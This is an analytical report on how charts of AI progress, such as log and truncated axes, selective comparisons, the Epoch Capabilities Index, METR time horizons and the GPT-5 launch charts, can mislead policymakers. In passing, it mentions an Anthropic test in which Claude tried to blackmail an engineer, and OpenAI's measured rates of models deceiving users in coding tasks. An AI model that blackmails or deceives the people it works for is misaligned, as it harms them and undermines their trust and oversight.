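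Epoch's choice of curve is conventional and probably does little harm among models that are close together, but over longer periods the benchmarks change. The ECI began rising faster around 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models and researchers published many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. If the new tests favour what the new models do best, the index will rise faster even if general ability does not. METR's chart shows a speed-up at about the same time, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR's longer tasks are also multi-step programming problems, whereas its shortest are single actions.

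The logarithm of a model's METR time horizon rises roughly linearly with its ECI score. A chart of the ECI on a linear axis therefore looks like METR's chart on a log axis, with a fairly straight line in both, while METR's horizons on a linear axis curve sharply upwards. An official who saw the ECI chart in one briefing and the linear METR chart in the next might think the experts disagreed about whether progress was steady or explosive. The charts look different because the ECI's unit already has something like a logarithm built in. Readers of METR's log chart can notice that its labels go up in multiples, but the labels on the ECI chart go up in equal steps, which don't reveal the logarithm.

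Claims about acceleration now rest partly on this index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its conclusion as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that Anthropic's progress on the ECI had roughly doubled. That ratio doesn't depend on where the index sets its zero or how large its points are, but it does depend on the points being evenly spaced. If points are easier to gain at the level Anthropic's models have now reached, the slope could double with no change in the pace of research.

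Outsiders should be able to check this, because an uneven stretch of the scale would affect every company whose models pass through it. The index would be the more likely cause if other developers' models also sped up on reaching the same scores, while a real acceleration would be more plausible if only Anthropic's did. The rest of the case is harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it.

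## Truncated axes and selective comparisons

Even a reader who understands a benchmark's unit depends on the chart designer's choices about where the axis starts and which results to include. A truncated axis starts above zero or shows only part of the possible range, which changes how the data look without removing any data points. A selective comparison, also known as cherry-picking, includes only the dates, rivals, benchmarks or test settings that favour one conclusion.

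A careful reader can correct for a truncated axis by checking its labels, but can't recover results the chart leaves out. In *Misinformed by Visualization*, Lo, Gupta and colleagues (2022) looked for flawed charts on search engines, social media and a forum for ugly charts. They found problems in 1,143 of the 6,500 images they examined and sorted the problems into 74 types. They classify cherry-picking as a problem at the input stage, before anyone draws the chart.

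Some selective comparisons can look like truncated axes. Starting the horizontal axis in 2024 removes every earlier result, while starting the vertical axis at 50% removes only empty space.

### What truncation does to a bar

If an axis runs from t to 100, the bar for a score s fills (s − t)/(100 − t) of the chart's height. Every difference between two bars is therefore 100/(100 − t) times as large as it would be on an axis that starts at 0. This factor is 2 for an axis that starts at 50 and 20 for one that starts at 95. It is the same for every difference, so truncating the axis doesn't change which gap is largest.

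Truncating the y-axis of a bar chart changes the ratios between bar heights. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News chart of tax rates in which the second bar is six times as tall as the first, although the second rate was only 1.13 times as high.

Truncation can even reverse a comparison of ratios. Suppose one developer's score rises from 60 to 80 and another's from 50 to 65. The first has the larger percentage gain, 33% against 30%. On an axis that starts at 40, the first developer's bar doubles in height, from 20 units to 40, while the second's becomes two and a half times as tall, from 10 units to 25, so the second developer seems to have improved faster. With these numbers, the reversal happens whenever the axis starts above 20.

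*To Cut or Not To Cut?* (Long and Kay, 2024) tested how well 122 people compared gaps and percentage changes on bar charts of monthly profits in two years. People asked which month had the larger gap between the years did about equally well with and without truncation. Those asked which month had the larger percentage change did 12.5 percentage points worse (95% interval 5.5 to 19.5) when truncation reversed the visual order. Truncation that preserved the order did no detectable harm.

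### Experiments on how large a difference looks

Long and Kay asked participants questions that had correct answers. In most other experiments on truncated axes, participants say how big a difference seems, and the effect of truncation is much harder to avoid.

Pandey, Rall and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (2015). They tested four ways of distorting a chart on 330 people, according to Infogram's *Study Asks, How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (2016). For truncation, they used a bar chart of access to safe drinking water in two invented towns and asked how much better off one town was, from 1 ("slightly better") to 5 ("substantially better").

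Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier (2019), in *A Lie Reveals the Truth*, repeated this test with 75 people per version and got similar results. The average rating was 1.61 with the full axis and 2.81 with the truncated one. A quarter of the people who saw the truncated chart gave the difference the top rating, though it looks insignificant on the full axis.

Ritchie and colleagues showed two more groups both versions of the chart, with an animation that turned one into the other. People who saw the truncated chart first gave an average of 1.88, clearly lower than with the truncated chart alone. Those who saw the full chart first gave 2.12, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The researchers had expected starting with the full chart to work better, because they thought an undistorted first impression would last. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, so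 the experiment is stronger evidence that seeing both charts helps than that the full chart has to come last.

Each participant in Ritchie's study rated a single chart. Correll and colleagues showed each person dozens, with the axis starting at 0, 25% or 50%, and asked them to rate the severity of the change on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, with 40 people, moving the start from 0 to 25% raised the average rating by 0.36, and moving it to 50% raised the rating further. The effect may be smaller than in Ritchie's study partly because of practice, since everyone first saw examples of every combination of slope and truncation. An official who sees one chart in a briefing is closer to Ritchie's participants than to Correll's.

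Many guides to chart design forbid truncation for bars but allow it for lines, on the grounds that a bar represents a value by its length, which truncation falsifies, while a line represents it by position. Correll and colleagues found no significant difference between bars and lines in the effect of truncation. This matters for AI because charts of its progress over time usually have lines or points.

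A common remedy is to mark where the axis is cut, for example with a break in the axis and the bars. In the second experiment, 32 people saw ordinary truncated bars, bars with such a break, and bars that faded out at the bottom. The marks made no reliable difference, although the overall test was borderline (p = 0.05) and a larger sample might have shown a small benefit.

The third experiment, with 25 people, tested whether truncation misleads people simply because they ignore the axis. Participants typed in the values of the first and last bars before giving their rating. Truncation did not make them misjudge the numerical change, but they still rated the same change as more severe when the axis started higher. So people can know that a score rose from 70% to 80% and still come away with the impression of a huge improvement. Mistakes with logarithmic axes are different because they come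 mostly from misreading the values.

Warnings have a limited effect for the same reason. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies in which truncation made differences seem larger, and the effect persisted after participants were taught about it. The effect appeared in 83.5% of participants, whereas random variation alone would lead at most half to rate the truncated charts higher.

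Graph literacy scores did not predict who was more affected. PhD students in both quantitative fields and the humanities were susceptible, and the quantitative students were only slightly more resistant without a warning. Ritchie and colleagues also found no significant difference by education, though people who scored higher on visual ability or familiarity with charts gave lower ratings.

Readers can also notice a truncated axis without concluding that it distorts the comparison. In interviews for *Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, many vocational students saw that an axis didn't start at zero but drew no conclusion from it. One just described an axis that began at 250 and went up in steps of 50. Only a few added that the bar heights therefore didn't match the values.

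### Truncated charts inside a story

Policymakers usually see charts alongside text. *Misleading graphs in context* (Driessen, Vos and colleagues, 2022) tested whether truncation still matters when a chart comes with a story. The study analysed answers from 247 US adults, who read about the Bluebeak, an invented bird that had spread to Denmark. Half read that the bird was endangered and half that it was damaging the local ecosystem. Each participant saw a line chart of the bird's growing population, with an axis that started either at zero or just below the data, then rated the situation from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good") and estimated the percentage increase.

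The story changed the average rating by 1.86 points, while truncation changed it by 0.25. The truncation effect was no longer significant once the researchers added graph literacy to the regression. They concluded that people might be less susceptible to misleading graphs than experts had thought.

The ratings don't support that conclusion very well, because the question was whether the situation was good. More endangered birds are good news and more invasive birds are bad news, however steep the line, so the ratings were bound to depend mostly on the type of bird. If truncation made the growth look faster, it should have raised the ratings for endangered birds and lowered them for invasive birds. It raised them slightly for both, which is hard to explain as a reaction to faster-looking growth.

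The estimates of the percentage increase are a better test, and here the truncated chart had a sizeable effect.

| Story | Average estimate, axis from zero | Average estimate, truncated axis |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive bird | 21.5% | 29.2% |
| Endangered bird | 17.3% | 28.4% |

The true increase was below 20%. In the simpler regression, truncation added 9.1 percentage points to the estimates (95% interval 5.9 to 12.4). Driessen and colleagues report that this effect, too, vanished when they included graph literacy, but this is because they added both the literacy score and its interaction with the type of chart. With the interaction included, the chart coefficient and its wide uncertainty describe the effect on someone who scored zero on the literacy test. The average score was about 1.7 out of 4, and at that average the fuller model also gives an effect of 9.1 points (5.68 + 1.96 × 1.74).

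The study therefore fits with the others better than its title suggests. Truncation made people overestimate growth even when a story accompanied the chart, but the story determined whether they viewed that growth favorably. In an AI briefing, a truncated axis could likewise affect how fast an official thinks AI is improving, while the surrounding text has much more influence on whether the official welcomes that improvement.

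### When a zero baseline hides a difference

An axis doesn't always need to start at zero. Correll and colleagues reproduce a chart of global temperature, tweeted by the magazine *National Review*, in which the warming almost disappears because the axis starts at 0 degrees Fahrenheit. That temperature has no special meaning for the climate, and starting the axis there only flattens the line. The same applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose zero is also arbitrary.

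Witt (2019), in *Graph Construction*, measured both overestimates and underestimates of effect size. In five experiments with 9 to 20 students each, participants saw graphs of invented memory-test scores and judged whether studying had no effect or a small, medium or big one. Witt followed the usual convention in psychology, which counts a difference of 0.3 standard deviations as small and 0.8 as big. The standard deviation was 10 points, so a big effect was only 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

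With the full scale, students judged 86% of the effects to be absent or small, although only half were. With an axis that only just fitted the data, they called 49% of the real effects big, when about a quarter to a third were. Students did best with axes covering one to two standard deviations, and Witt recommends about 1.5. Even then, their ratings in the second experiment rose only about half as fast as the true effects, compared with under a third as fast on the other two axes.

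Witt's rule works because psychologists have agreed on what counts as a big effect. AI benchmarks have no such agreed standard, and a difference in scores can be large for one purpose and trivial for another. Suppose one model scores 96% on a benchmark and its successor scores 98%. The score has risen by two points, or about 2%, but the share of wrong answers has halved, from 4% to 2%. The table shows how these results look on three bar charts, each 20 centimetres tall.

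| Chart | Older model's bar | Newer model's bar | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, axis from 0 to 100% | 19.2 cm | 19.6 cm | No real change |
| Score, axis from 95% to 100% | 4 cm | 12 cm | Three times as good |
| Errors, axis from 0 to 5% | 16 cm | 8 cm | Half as many mistakes |

The first chart starts its axis at zero, as the rule requires, but hides a difference that may matter a great deal. If a model must complete twenty steps in a row without a mistake, a 96% success rate per step gives it a 44% chance of finishing, and a 98% rate gives it 67%. A company that handles 100,000 requests a day would have 2,000 fewer failures at 98% than at 96%. The improvement saves little, however, if a person has to check every answer anyway.

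The second chart makes the difference visible but exaggerates it, since the newer model is not three times as good in any respect. The third chart seems the best of the three for anyone who cares about failures. Its axis starts at zero, so the heights of its bars are in the right proportion.

Charts of errors aren't always fairer, though. Going from 99.8% to 99.9% accuracy also halves the errors, and few users would notice. A model that improves from 2% to 4% has doubled the number of tasks it can do, while its errors have fallen only from 98% to 96%. Someone who wants to make progress look large can chart successes for weak models and errors for strong ones.

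A halving of errors may also be partly luck. On a benchmark of 500 questions, scores of 96% and 98% mean 20 and 10 wrong answers. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so the two-point gain falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. On 1,000 questions, the same gain would clearly pass it. The models usually answer the same questions, so comparing their results question by question would be a more sensitive test, but headline scores don't include that data. If the 2% of questions that the newer model got wrong are faulty, it has no genuine errors left.

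### Accurate charts that mislead

Most misleading charts may not rely on truncation, although it gets much of the attention in guides to honest charts. *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) studied how people used charts in arguments about COVID-19 on Twitter. Its dataset of 9,958 posts with relevant charts came from randomly sampling 2.2 billion posts, using two machine-learning models to find likely charts and checking 33,808 posts by hand.

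Truncated axes and other familiar violations of design rules were rare, and were about as common in posts that supported conspiracy theories or misinformation as in neutral posts. More than half of the charts were screenshots from reputable sources. People who wanted to mislead usually took a sound chart, pointed to a striking feature and supplied their own explanation for it. One post used the Mexican government's chart of COVID-19 cases and attributed a fall in cases to ivermectin, which had not worked against the disease in clinical trials. Another used a chart of annual deaths in Sweden to argue that people were exaggerating the pandemic, although the data for 2020 were incomplete.

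Lisnic and colleagues call such charts "vulnerable". The data are accurate and the designer meant no harm, but important context is missing. The Swedish chart also involves selection by date, since it compares part of a year with whole years.

Lisnic and colleagues note nearly the opposite pattern in Lo's collection, where only 7% of the charts plot the data faithfully but carry a misleading message. The results probably differ because the two studies found their charts in different ways. Lo and colleagues searched for charts that people had already labelled as misleading, and people notice a strange axis more easily than a missing year. Lisnic and colleagues sampled charts on a topic, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Their sample better represents the charts readers ordinarily see, although social media arguments about a pandemic may differ from companies' announcements about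 AI.

### The GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI showed a conspicuously badly drawn bar chart in its live presentation launching GPT-5 in August 2025. The chart compared three models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. GPT-5 scored 74.9% when it reasoned before answering and 52.8% when it did not. Of OpenAI's earlier models, o3 scored 69.1% and GPT-4o scored 30.8%.

The bars for o3 and GPT-4o had the same height, although o3's score was more than twice GPT-4o's. The part of GPT-5's bar representing its 52.8% score without reasoning was taller than o3's bar for 69.1%. No choice of axis could have produced this, because even a truncated axis puts higher scores above lower ones. A viewer who looked only at the bars would have concluded that o3 was no better than GPT-4o, and that GPT-5 easily beat both even without reasoning. In fact, o3 had already made most of the progress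 from GPT-4o to GPT-5. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 5.8 points higher than o3, with about 19% fewer failures, and GPT-5 without reasoning scored well below o3.

A second chart, about how often models deceived their users, had a different fault, an incorrect label. For deception in coding tasks, GPT-5's bar was shorter than o3's, but the labels gave 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3. OpenAI's written announcement put GPT-5's rate at 16.5%, which is consistent with the shorter bar. A viewer who checked the labels, as is usually advisable, would have thought GPT-5 was slightly more deceptive than o3, when it was about a third as deceptive on this test.

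Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the charts a "mega chart screwup", and OpenAI published corrected versions. It was probably an honest mistake, since someone trying to deceive readers would hardly print the true scores above such obviously wrong bars. The printed scores also made the mistake easy to catch.

The choice of data in the same comparison attracted less attention than the misdrawn bars, and correcting the bars did not change it. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its own older models and left out Claude Opus 4.1, for which Anthropic had reported 74.5% two days earlier. A viewer might therefore have assumed that GPT-5's 74.9% was far ahead of the field. OpenAI had also run only 477 of the 500 problems, because the other 23 did not work reliably on its systems. GPT-5's score on the full set could have been anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, depending on how many of those 23 it would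 have solved. Anthropic's figure lies inside that range, so the published scores were not enough to establish which model was better.

### Private tests and public rankings

Selection is hardest to detect when the missing results were never public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rate and rank the models. Singh and colleagues found that some developers could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

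Choosing the best of many results inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose luck in the voting gives each version's rating a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of 27 such ratings will be about 20 points above the true level, while the higher of two will be about 6 points above it. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons instead of 50%. This small difference can move a model up several places when the leading models have similar ratings.

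Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so its top-rated one was probably better than the rest as well as luckier. Developers also have good reasons to test several versions before a release, but a reader who sees one rating assumes it came from one attempt. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study and said any developer could submit more models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but their argument about picking the best of many results holds regardless.

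When Meta released Llama 4, it also advertised a rating that put Llama 4 Maverick second on the Arena leaderboard, but the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, though not prominently. The version that people could download came 32nd when the Arena tested it.

### Settings and starting points

In 2026, the choice of test settings could matter more than the choice of model. ARC Prize published two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, one with its hidden reasoning preserved between moves and one without. If a company showed only the higher score beside a rival's score from the standard set-up, both numbers would be correct, but readers would credit the model with a lead that came mostly from the software around it. A critic could mislead people just as badly by showing only the lower score.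 The same problem arose when OpenAI's o1 and o3 appeared on one chart at very different costs.

The choice of starting point also affects the apparent rate of progress. The price of an ARC-AGI-1 result fell 390-fold in a year measured from one o3 run, or 53-fold in eleven months (about 76-fold a year) measured from another. An official who budgeted for the same rate to continue for another year would expect a $100 task to cost 26 cents using the first figure and $1.32 using the second.

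## From misread charts to policymakers' beliefs

There is good evidence that officials receive charts of AI progress, only indirect evidence that they misread them, and hardly any on whether a misreading would change their decisions.

### Where officials see AI charts

The safety report by Bengio and colleagues is the clearest case of exposure. Its first chapter has four charts about AI progress, which show benchmark scores since April 2023, one model's accuracy as it uses more inference compute, the training compute of leading models since 2012, and the length of software tasks that models complete 80% of the time. None of the captions mentions whether an axis is logarithmic, so readers have to tell from the axis labels. The training compute chart almost certainly has a log axis, because fivefold growth a year over 13 years multiplies compute by more than a billion.

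The caption on inference compute says that more computing time gives "substantially better results" but doesn't mention the cost. Ord worries about charts like this. But some pages later, the text warns that developers will need ever larger investments to keep improving at the same rate. It puts the compute for a leading training run at about $500 million, rising to between $1 billion and $10 billion for the next generation. It also cites GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied. Officials who read the whole chapter will learn about diminishing returns regardless of the axis, but those who skim the charts may not.

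The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI systems, uses a linear axis for its main chart of this kind. The chart plots the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete half the time, with labels every 15 minutes from zero to 1 hour 45 minutes. British officials therefore saw the growth as a curve bending upwards, not a straight line. The text gives a doubling time of roughly eight months, describes that figure as an upper bound and warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast. But the summary at the front says "performance in some areas" is doubling every eight months, when the length of the tasks had doubled, not performance. Coast FM made the same mistake about METR's results.

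Some officials had probably seen similar charts before. The AI Security Institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Outsiders can't check which axes any earlier charts used.

The most direct link between a trend line and government planning is in a later update, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which says the institute tracks the pace of progress "to help inform how governments prepare for frontier AI". In February 2026 the institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for task length from eight months to 4.7. Over two years, the first estimate implies an eightfold increase and the second a 34-fold increase. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. The institute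 acknowledges that it has only six tasks of eight hours or more and that it timed human experts on little more than a third of its tasks. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

Economic officials also see this kind of data in other forms. The Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) reproduces METR's time horizons and, for readers who can't use the chart, lists them in hours in a table. GPT-2 and GPT-3 both appear as 0 because the table rounds to two decimal places, which turns anything below 18 seconds into 0. A log axis would have shown the growth between them. The table lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 11.98 hours, with a note that confidence intervals are omitted. METR's interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-5.4, released a month later, appears at 5.7 hours, so an economist who took both figures at face value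 might think that progress had reversed.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, says on its first page that many measures of AI "are doubling every few months and increasing manyfold each year". AI News reports that the paper cites fourfold yearly growth in training compute since 2010, a seven-month doubling of task length, and a cost per token that falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Such rates are hard to picture even when they are written out rather than charted. Fourfold yearly growth multiplies compute by about a billion over 15 years. At the cited rates of price decline, output that costs $100 now would cost between about 11 cents and $11 a year later. The paper's opening comparison with the Industrial Revolution reappears in the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the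 president's annual economic report.

Legislators may see fewer charts than their staff do. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes a House hearing on competition with China at which the senior Democrat played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a rogue AI army. A Republican asked about an Anthropic test in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. People can understand a film clip or an anecdote without reading a chart, and both are probably easier to remember than a doubling time.

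Charts of AI progress reach governments, but nobody has recorded how many officials look at them or for how long. Their axes vary, and much of the message is stated in text as a rate. An official who reads "doubling every seven months" can underestimate the result without having seen a chart.

### How officials handle evidence

Researchers have run several experiments on how policymakers use evidence. None tested a logarithmic axis, but the results don't suggest that holding office protects anyone from ordinary mistakes.

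The study closest to the problem of log scales is *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, in which Toma and Bell (2024) asked US government policymakers how much various programmes were worth. Other things being equal, a programme's value should rise in proportion to its impact, but the policymakers' valuations had an elasticity of only 0.33, meaning that a 1% larger impact raised the valuation by about 0.33%. This elasticity is the slope of the line on a log-log chart of valuation against impact, so ten times the impact raised the valuation by a factor of only 10^0.33, or about 2.1. The general public was even less sensitive, with an elasticity of 0.21.

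These officials compressed large differences even without a log axis. If they treat costs the same way, which Toma and Bell did not test, a tenfold rise in the price of running an AI model will feel more like a doubling. Replacing the log axis with a linear one might then help less than Ord's argument suggests. But small changes in format helped considerably. Showing two programmes side by side, or converting the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected, raised the policymakers' elasticity by 0.20, to 0.53. At that elasticity, they would value a programme with ten times the impact only about 3.4 times as highly.

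Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, asked people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops to estimate the effects of development programmes, gave them results from studies and asked again. Policymakers paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were, and they changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. Officials with these habits would take the Federal Reserve's figure of 11.98 hours too literally, and might do so even if the interval were printed beside it. A longer time horizon may be good news to a minister for industry but bad news to a minister for security, so the two might update by different amounts from the same point on a chart.

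Prior attitudes distort how people read even simple figures. In one experiment in *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) gave development professionals at the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development the same figures, presented either as a test of a skin cream or as evidence about minimum wages. The professionals interpreted the figures less accurately when they concerned minimum wages, and their ideology influenced their mistakes, even though both organisations expect staff to follow the evidence. Discussion with colleagues seemed to reduce some of the biases, which is encouraging because officials rarely decide alone.

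Elected politicians behave similarly. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of 954 Danish politicians, who were shown small tables of how satisfied people were with two providers of a service. The politicians were worse at identifying the better provider when the labels "public" and "private" made the answer unwelcome. More evidence strengthened this effect, though the researchers had expected the opposite. By analogy, seeing many clearer charts might not change the mind of a politician who already thinks AI is a bubble.

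Experts also make mistakes with compound growth, and officials rely on them to do the arithmetic. Bengio and colleagues report that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 a year, and write that progress at the upper end of this range could give equivalent capabilities for 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But a factor of 6 a year compounds to about 1,300 over four years, and a total reduction of 10 to 100 would need a yearly factor of only 1.8 to 3.2. Perhaps they expect progress to slow, but as written, their estimate understates the reduction implied by the upper-end rate by more than tenfold.

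The same chapter gives two figures for how much training compute could grow by 2030, 125-fold in the summary and about 3,000-fold in the main text. Fivefold annual growth would produce the first in three years and the second in five, so the calculations may start from different dates. An official planning electricity supply would still want to know which figure to use.

### What nobody has tested here

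None of the experiments described here showed officials or the public an AI chart and then measured their beliefs or choices. The closest evidence on decisions comes from the COVID-19 experiments, which had mixed results.

Information can change what officials do. In *How Research Affects Policy*, a study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) found that telling mayors about research on reminder letters for taxpayers made their municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But that policy was cheap and had a clear result behind it. A trend line in an AI briefing doesn't come with an obvious next step, so its effect on decisions is probably smaller.

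Researchers could feasibly test officials' comprehension of log charts directly. Romano and colleagues found that 41% of people answered correctly with a log chart and 84% with a linear one. If the gap were as large among officials, a randomised experiment with about 16 in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a shift in support for a policy from 50% to 60% would take about 385 in each group. Baekgaard and colleagues recruited more officials than that in total, but few countries have so many politicians who work on AI. Researchers could therefore find out fairly soon whether officials misread these charts, but may never find out precisely how much misreading them changes officials' votes.

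### Which way the errors run

Without such a test, one can still ask what each misreading would do if officials made it. The table gives the most likely mistakes.

| Chart | Misreading | Resulting belief |
|---|---|---|
| Capability over time, log vertical axis | The line adds the same amount each year | AI is improving more slowly than it is |
| Capability over time, linear vertical axis | The latest bend marks a new take-off | AI has only just begun to accelerate |
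| Score against cost, log horizontal axis | Each equal step costs the same amount | Further gains are cheaper than they are |

The top row applies to how fast growth looks, not to forecasts, where a log axis often helps. So different charts could mislead an official who wants to know whether to worry and one who wants to know what models will do next year.

#### Compute thresholds

Some laws apply extra rules to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs have now passed 10^26 operations.

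Suppose companies ask legislators to raise such a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. On a log chart, the line moves up by one labelled step, which looks like a modest technical adjustment, but developers could then use ten times as much compute before the rule applied. For the leading developers, whose training compute grows fivefold a year, this would delay the rule by only about 17 months. The exemption could last much longer for smaller developers, whose compute may grow more slowly. A log axis is quite good for judging when the leaders will cross a threshold, but poor for judging how much compute the rule leaves out.

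A bigger problem is that a chart of training compute omits improvements in algorithms and gains from inference compute, so an official who reads it correctly could still set a threshold that misses the models they are worried about. If algorithms improve by a factor of 2 to 6 a year, in three years a model trained with just under the threshold amount of compute could match one that would need 8 to 216 times as much today. Models can also become more capable after training by using more inference compute. The AI Security Institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons. In its simulated attacks on company networks, it allows up to 100 million and expects results to keep improving beyond that.

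#### Public investment

For spending decisions, the dangerous mistake is misreading the cost axis. Suppose a ministry raises its spending on a national AI model from €10 million to €100 million, and the model's benchmark score rises by 10 points. If the chart has a log cost axis and the trend continues in a straight line, the next 10 points are the same distance along that axis. An official who thinks equal distances mean equal amounts of money will ask for another €90 million, but that will buy only 2.8 points, and the full 10 would cost €900 million.

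The error described so far leads to overspending, or at least to disappointment. But an official who corrects it can make the opposite error by forgetting that costs fall. If better algorithms alone cut the compute required by two-thirds each year, the €1 billion model will cost about €110 million in two years. The ministry might do better to wait, unless it needs the model now or wants its engineers to learn by building one. A log-x chart drawn at a single date doesn't help the ministry decide whether to wait.

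Whether returns are diminishing depends on the unit used to measure output. According to the Federal Reserve, capital spending by big technology companies rose 3.3-fold, from about $48 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the same period, the longest horizon in its METR table rose roughly 170-fold, from about four minutes to 12 hours. Measured in hours of human work, output grew far faster than spending. The comparison is rough because the spending covers more than AI and much of it pays for computing that companies will use later. Hours may also exaggerate gains in ability. Still, an advocate of public investment could make a fair case from these figures, and a sceptic could make one from a log-x chart of benchmark scores, without either misreading the data.

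#### The urgency of regulation

Laws take years to write and apply, so legislators need to anticipate what AI will be able to do when the rules take effect. The table shows what different assumptions imply for a law that takes two years, starting from METR's figure of 27 hours in November 2026.

| Assumption about growth | Horizon after two years | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds about 24 hours a year, as in the past year | 75 hours | 2 |
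| Doubles every seven months | 290 hours | 7 |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 2,700 hours | 69 |

The top row shows what an official would expect after mistaking the straight line on a log chart for steady addition. The second row shows what the official would expect after reading the line correctly but using the doubling time that METR published in March 2025, which the safety report still used in 2026. Misreading the axis makes the first forecast almost four times too low compared with the second. Using the old doubling time makes the second forecast more than nine times too low compared with the third. An out-of-date doubling time may therefore distort officials' sense of urgency more than a misread axis does, and it affects even people who understand logarithms.

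None of these rows is a safe prediction. Growth could slow, and the horizon covers only tasks with checkable answers. An official who treated the last row as certain might rush through a badly drafted law. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers risk either underestimating capabilities that emerge quickly or overreacting to advances that may not lead to practical uses, and they recommend planning for several scenarios. The false take-off on a linear chart particularly encourages overreaction.

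Misreading the cost axis also affects urgency, but in the other direction. Officials who think further gains are cheap may expect many companies and governments to be able to afford them soon, which is a reason to regulate quickly and widely. If they knew how expensive the best results are, they might think it enough to watch a few large developers. That would be risky in cybersecurity, because a government-backed attacker may be willing to pay 40 times as much for a successful attack, and prices tend to fall anyway.

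The errors can therefore bias the same official in opposite directions. Believing that improvement is slow makes haste seem unnecessary and could lead the official to invest too little, while believing that it is cheap makes haste seem worthwhile and could lead them to invest too much.

### Influences that compete with charts

The words around a chart probably affect what officials think should be done more than its axis does, much as readers' view of the Bluebeak's spread depended mostly on the story. Writing on AI often gives both a number and a reaction to it, so readers hardly need to interpret a slope. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours, and suggests that policymakers may need to "brace for impact". The first policy-relevant observation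 in Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* is that progress is very fast.

Other texts give policymakers reasons to expect smaller effects. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that faster work on individual tasks doesn't automatically raise productivity or wages across the economy. A senator who accepts this could read METR's chart correctly and still expect modest economic effects for some years.

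Advisers can correct a misreading before it reaches a minister, or introduce one, as the British summary's confusion of task length with performance shows. A good adviser would know the axis, the date of the estimate and how much the models spent, but may get only one page to explain them. The minister then acts on what the adviser wrote without seeing the chart.

Officials also use AI themselves, but this experience, though vivid, is an unreliable guide to progress. Bengio and colleagues call current abilities "jagged" because models can excel at hard problems and fail at some simple ones. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a reference may dismiss a chart of rapid progress, while someone who watches it write a working program may trust forecasts too readily. Many people also use cheaper models than the ones at the top of a chart, so their experience lags behind what the chart shows.

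Party and national rivalries influence policymakers before they look at the data. The House hearing was titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and the Council of Economic Advisers quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the AI race. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, fast progress is a reason to build faster, and so is slow progress if a rival might catch up. The slope of a line on a chart therefore has little influence on whether policymakers choose to build faster.

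Lobbying is a further complication, because AI companies draw many of the charts and have an interest in policymakers' decisions. A company that wants public money for data centres can show steady gains on a log cost axis. If it wants lighter rules, it can use the same chart to point out how expensive each further gain is. Critics of the industry can cite the expense to oppose public funding, or the steady gains to argue for stricter rules. An official's briefing may include a chart because someone had already settled on a policy and looked for a chart to support it.

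## Chart designs that show costs and diminishing returns

An official usually looks at a chart of AI progress to find out what has happened, what is likely to happen next or what the next gain will cost. No single chart works well for all three purposes. A log axis helps readers see where a trend is heading, but it makes amounts hard to judge, and readers need to judge amounts to see diminishing returns. Designers therefore need to decide which purpose a chart will serve before they choose its axis.

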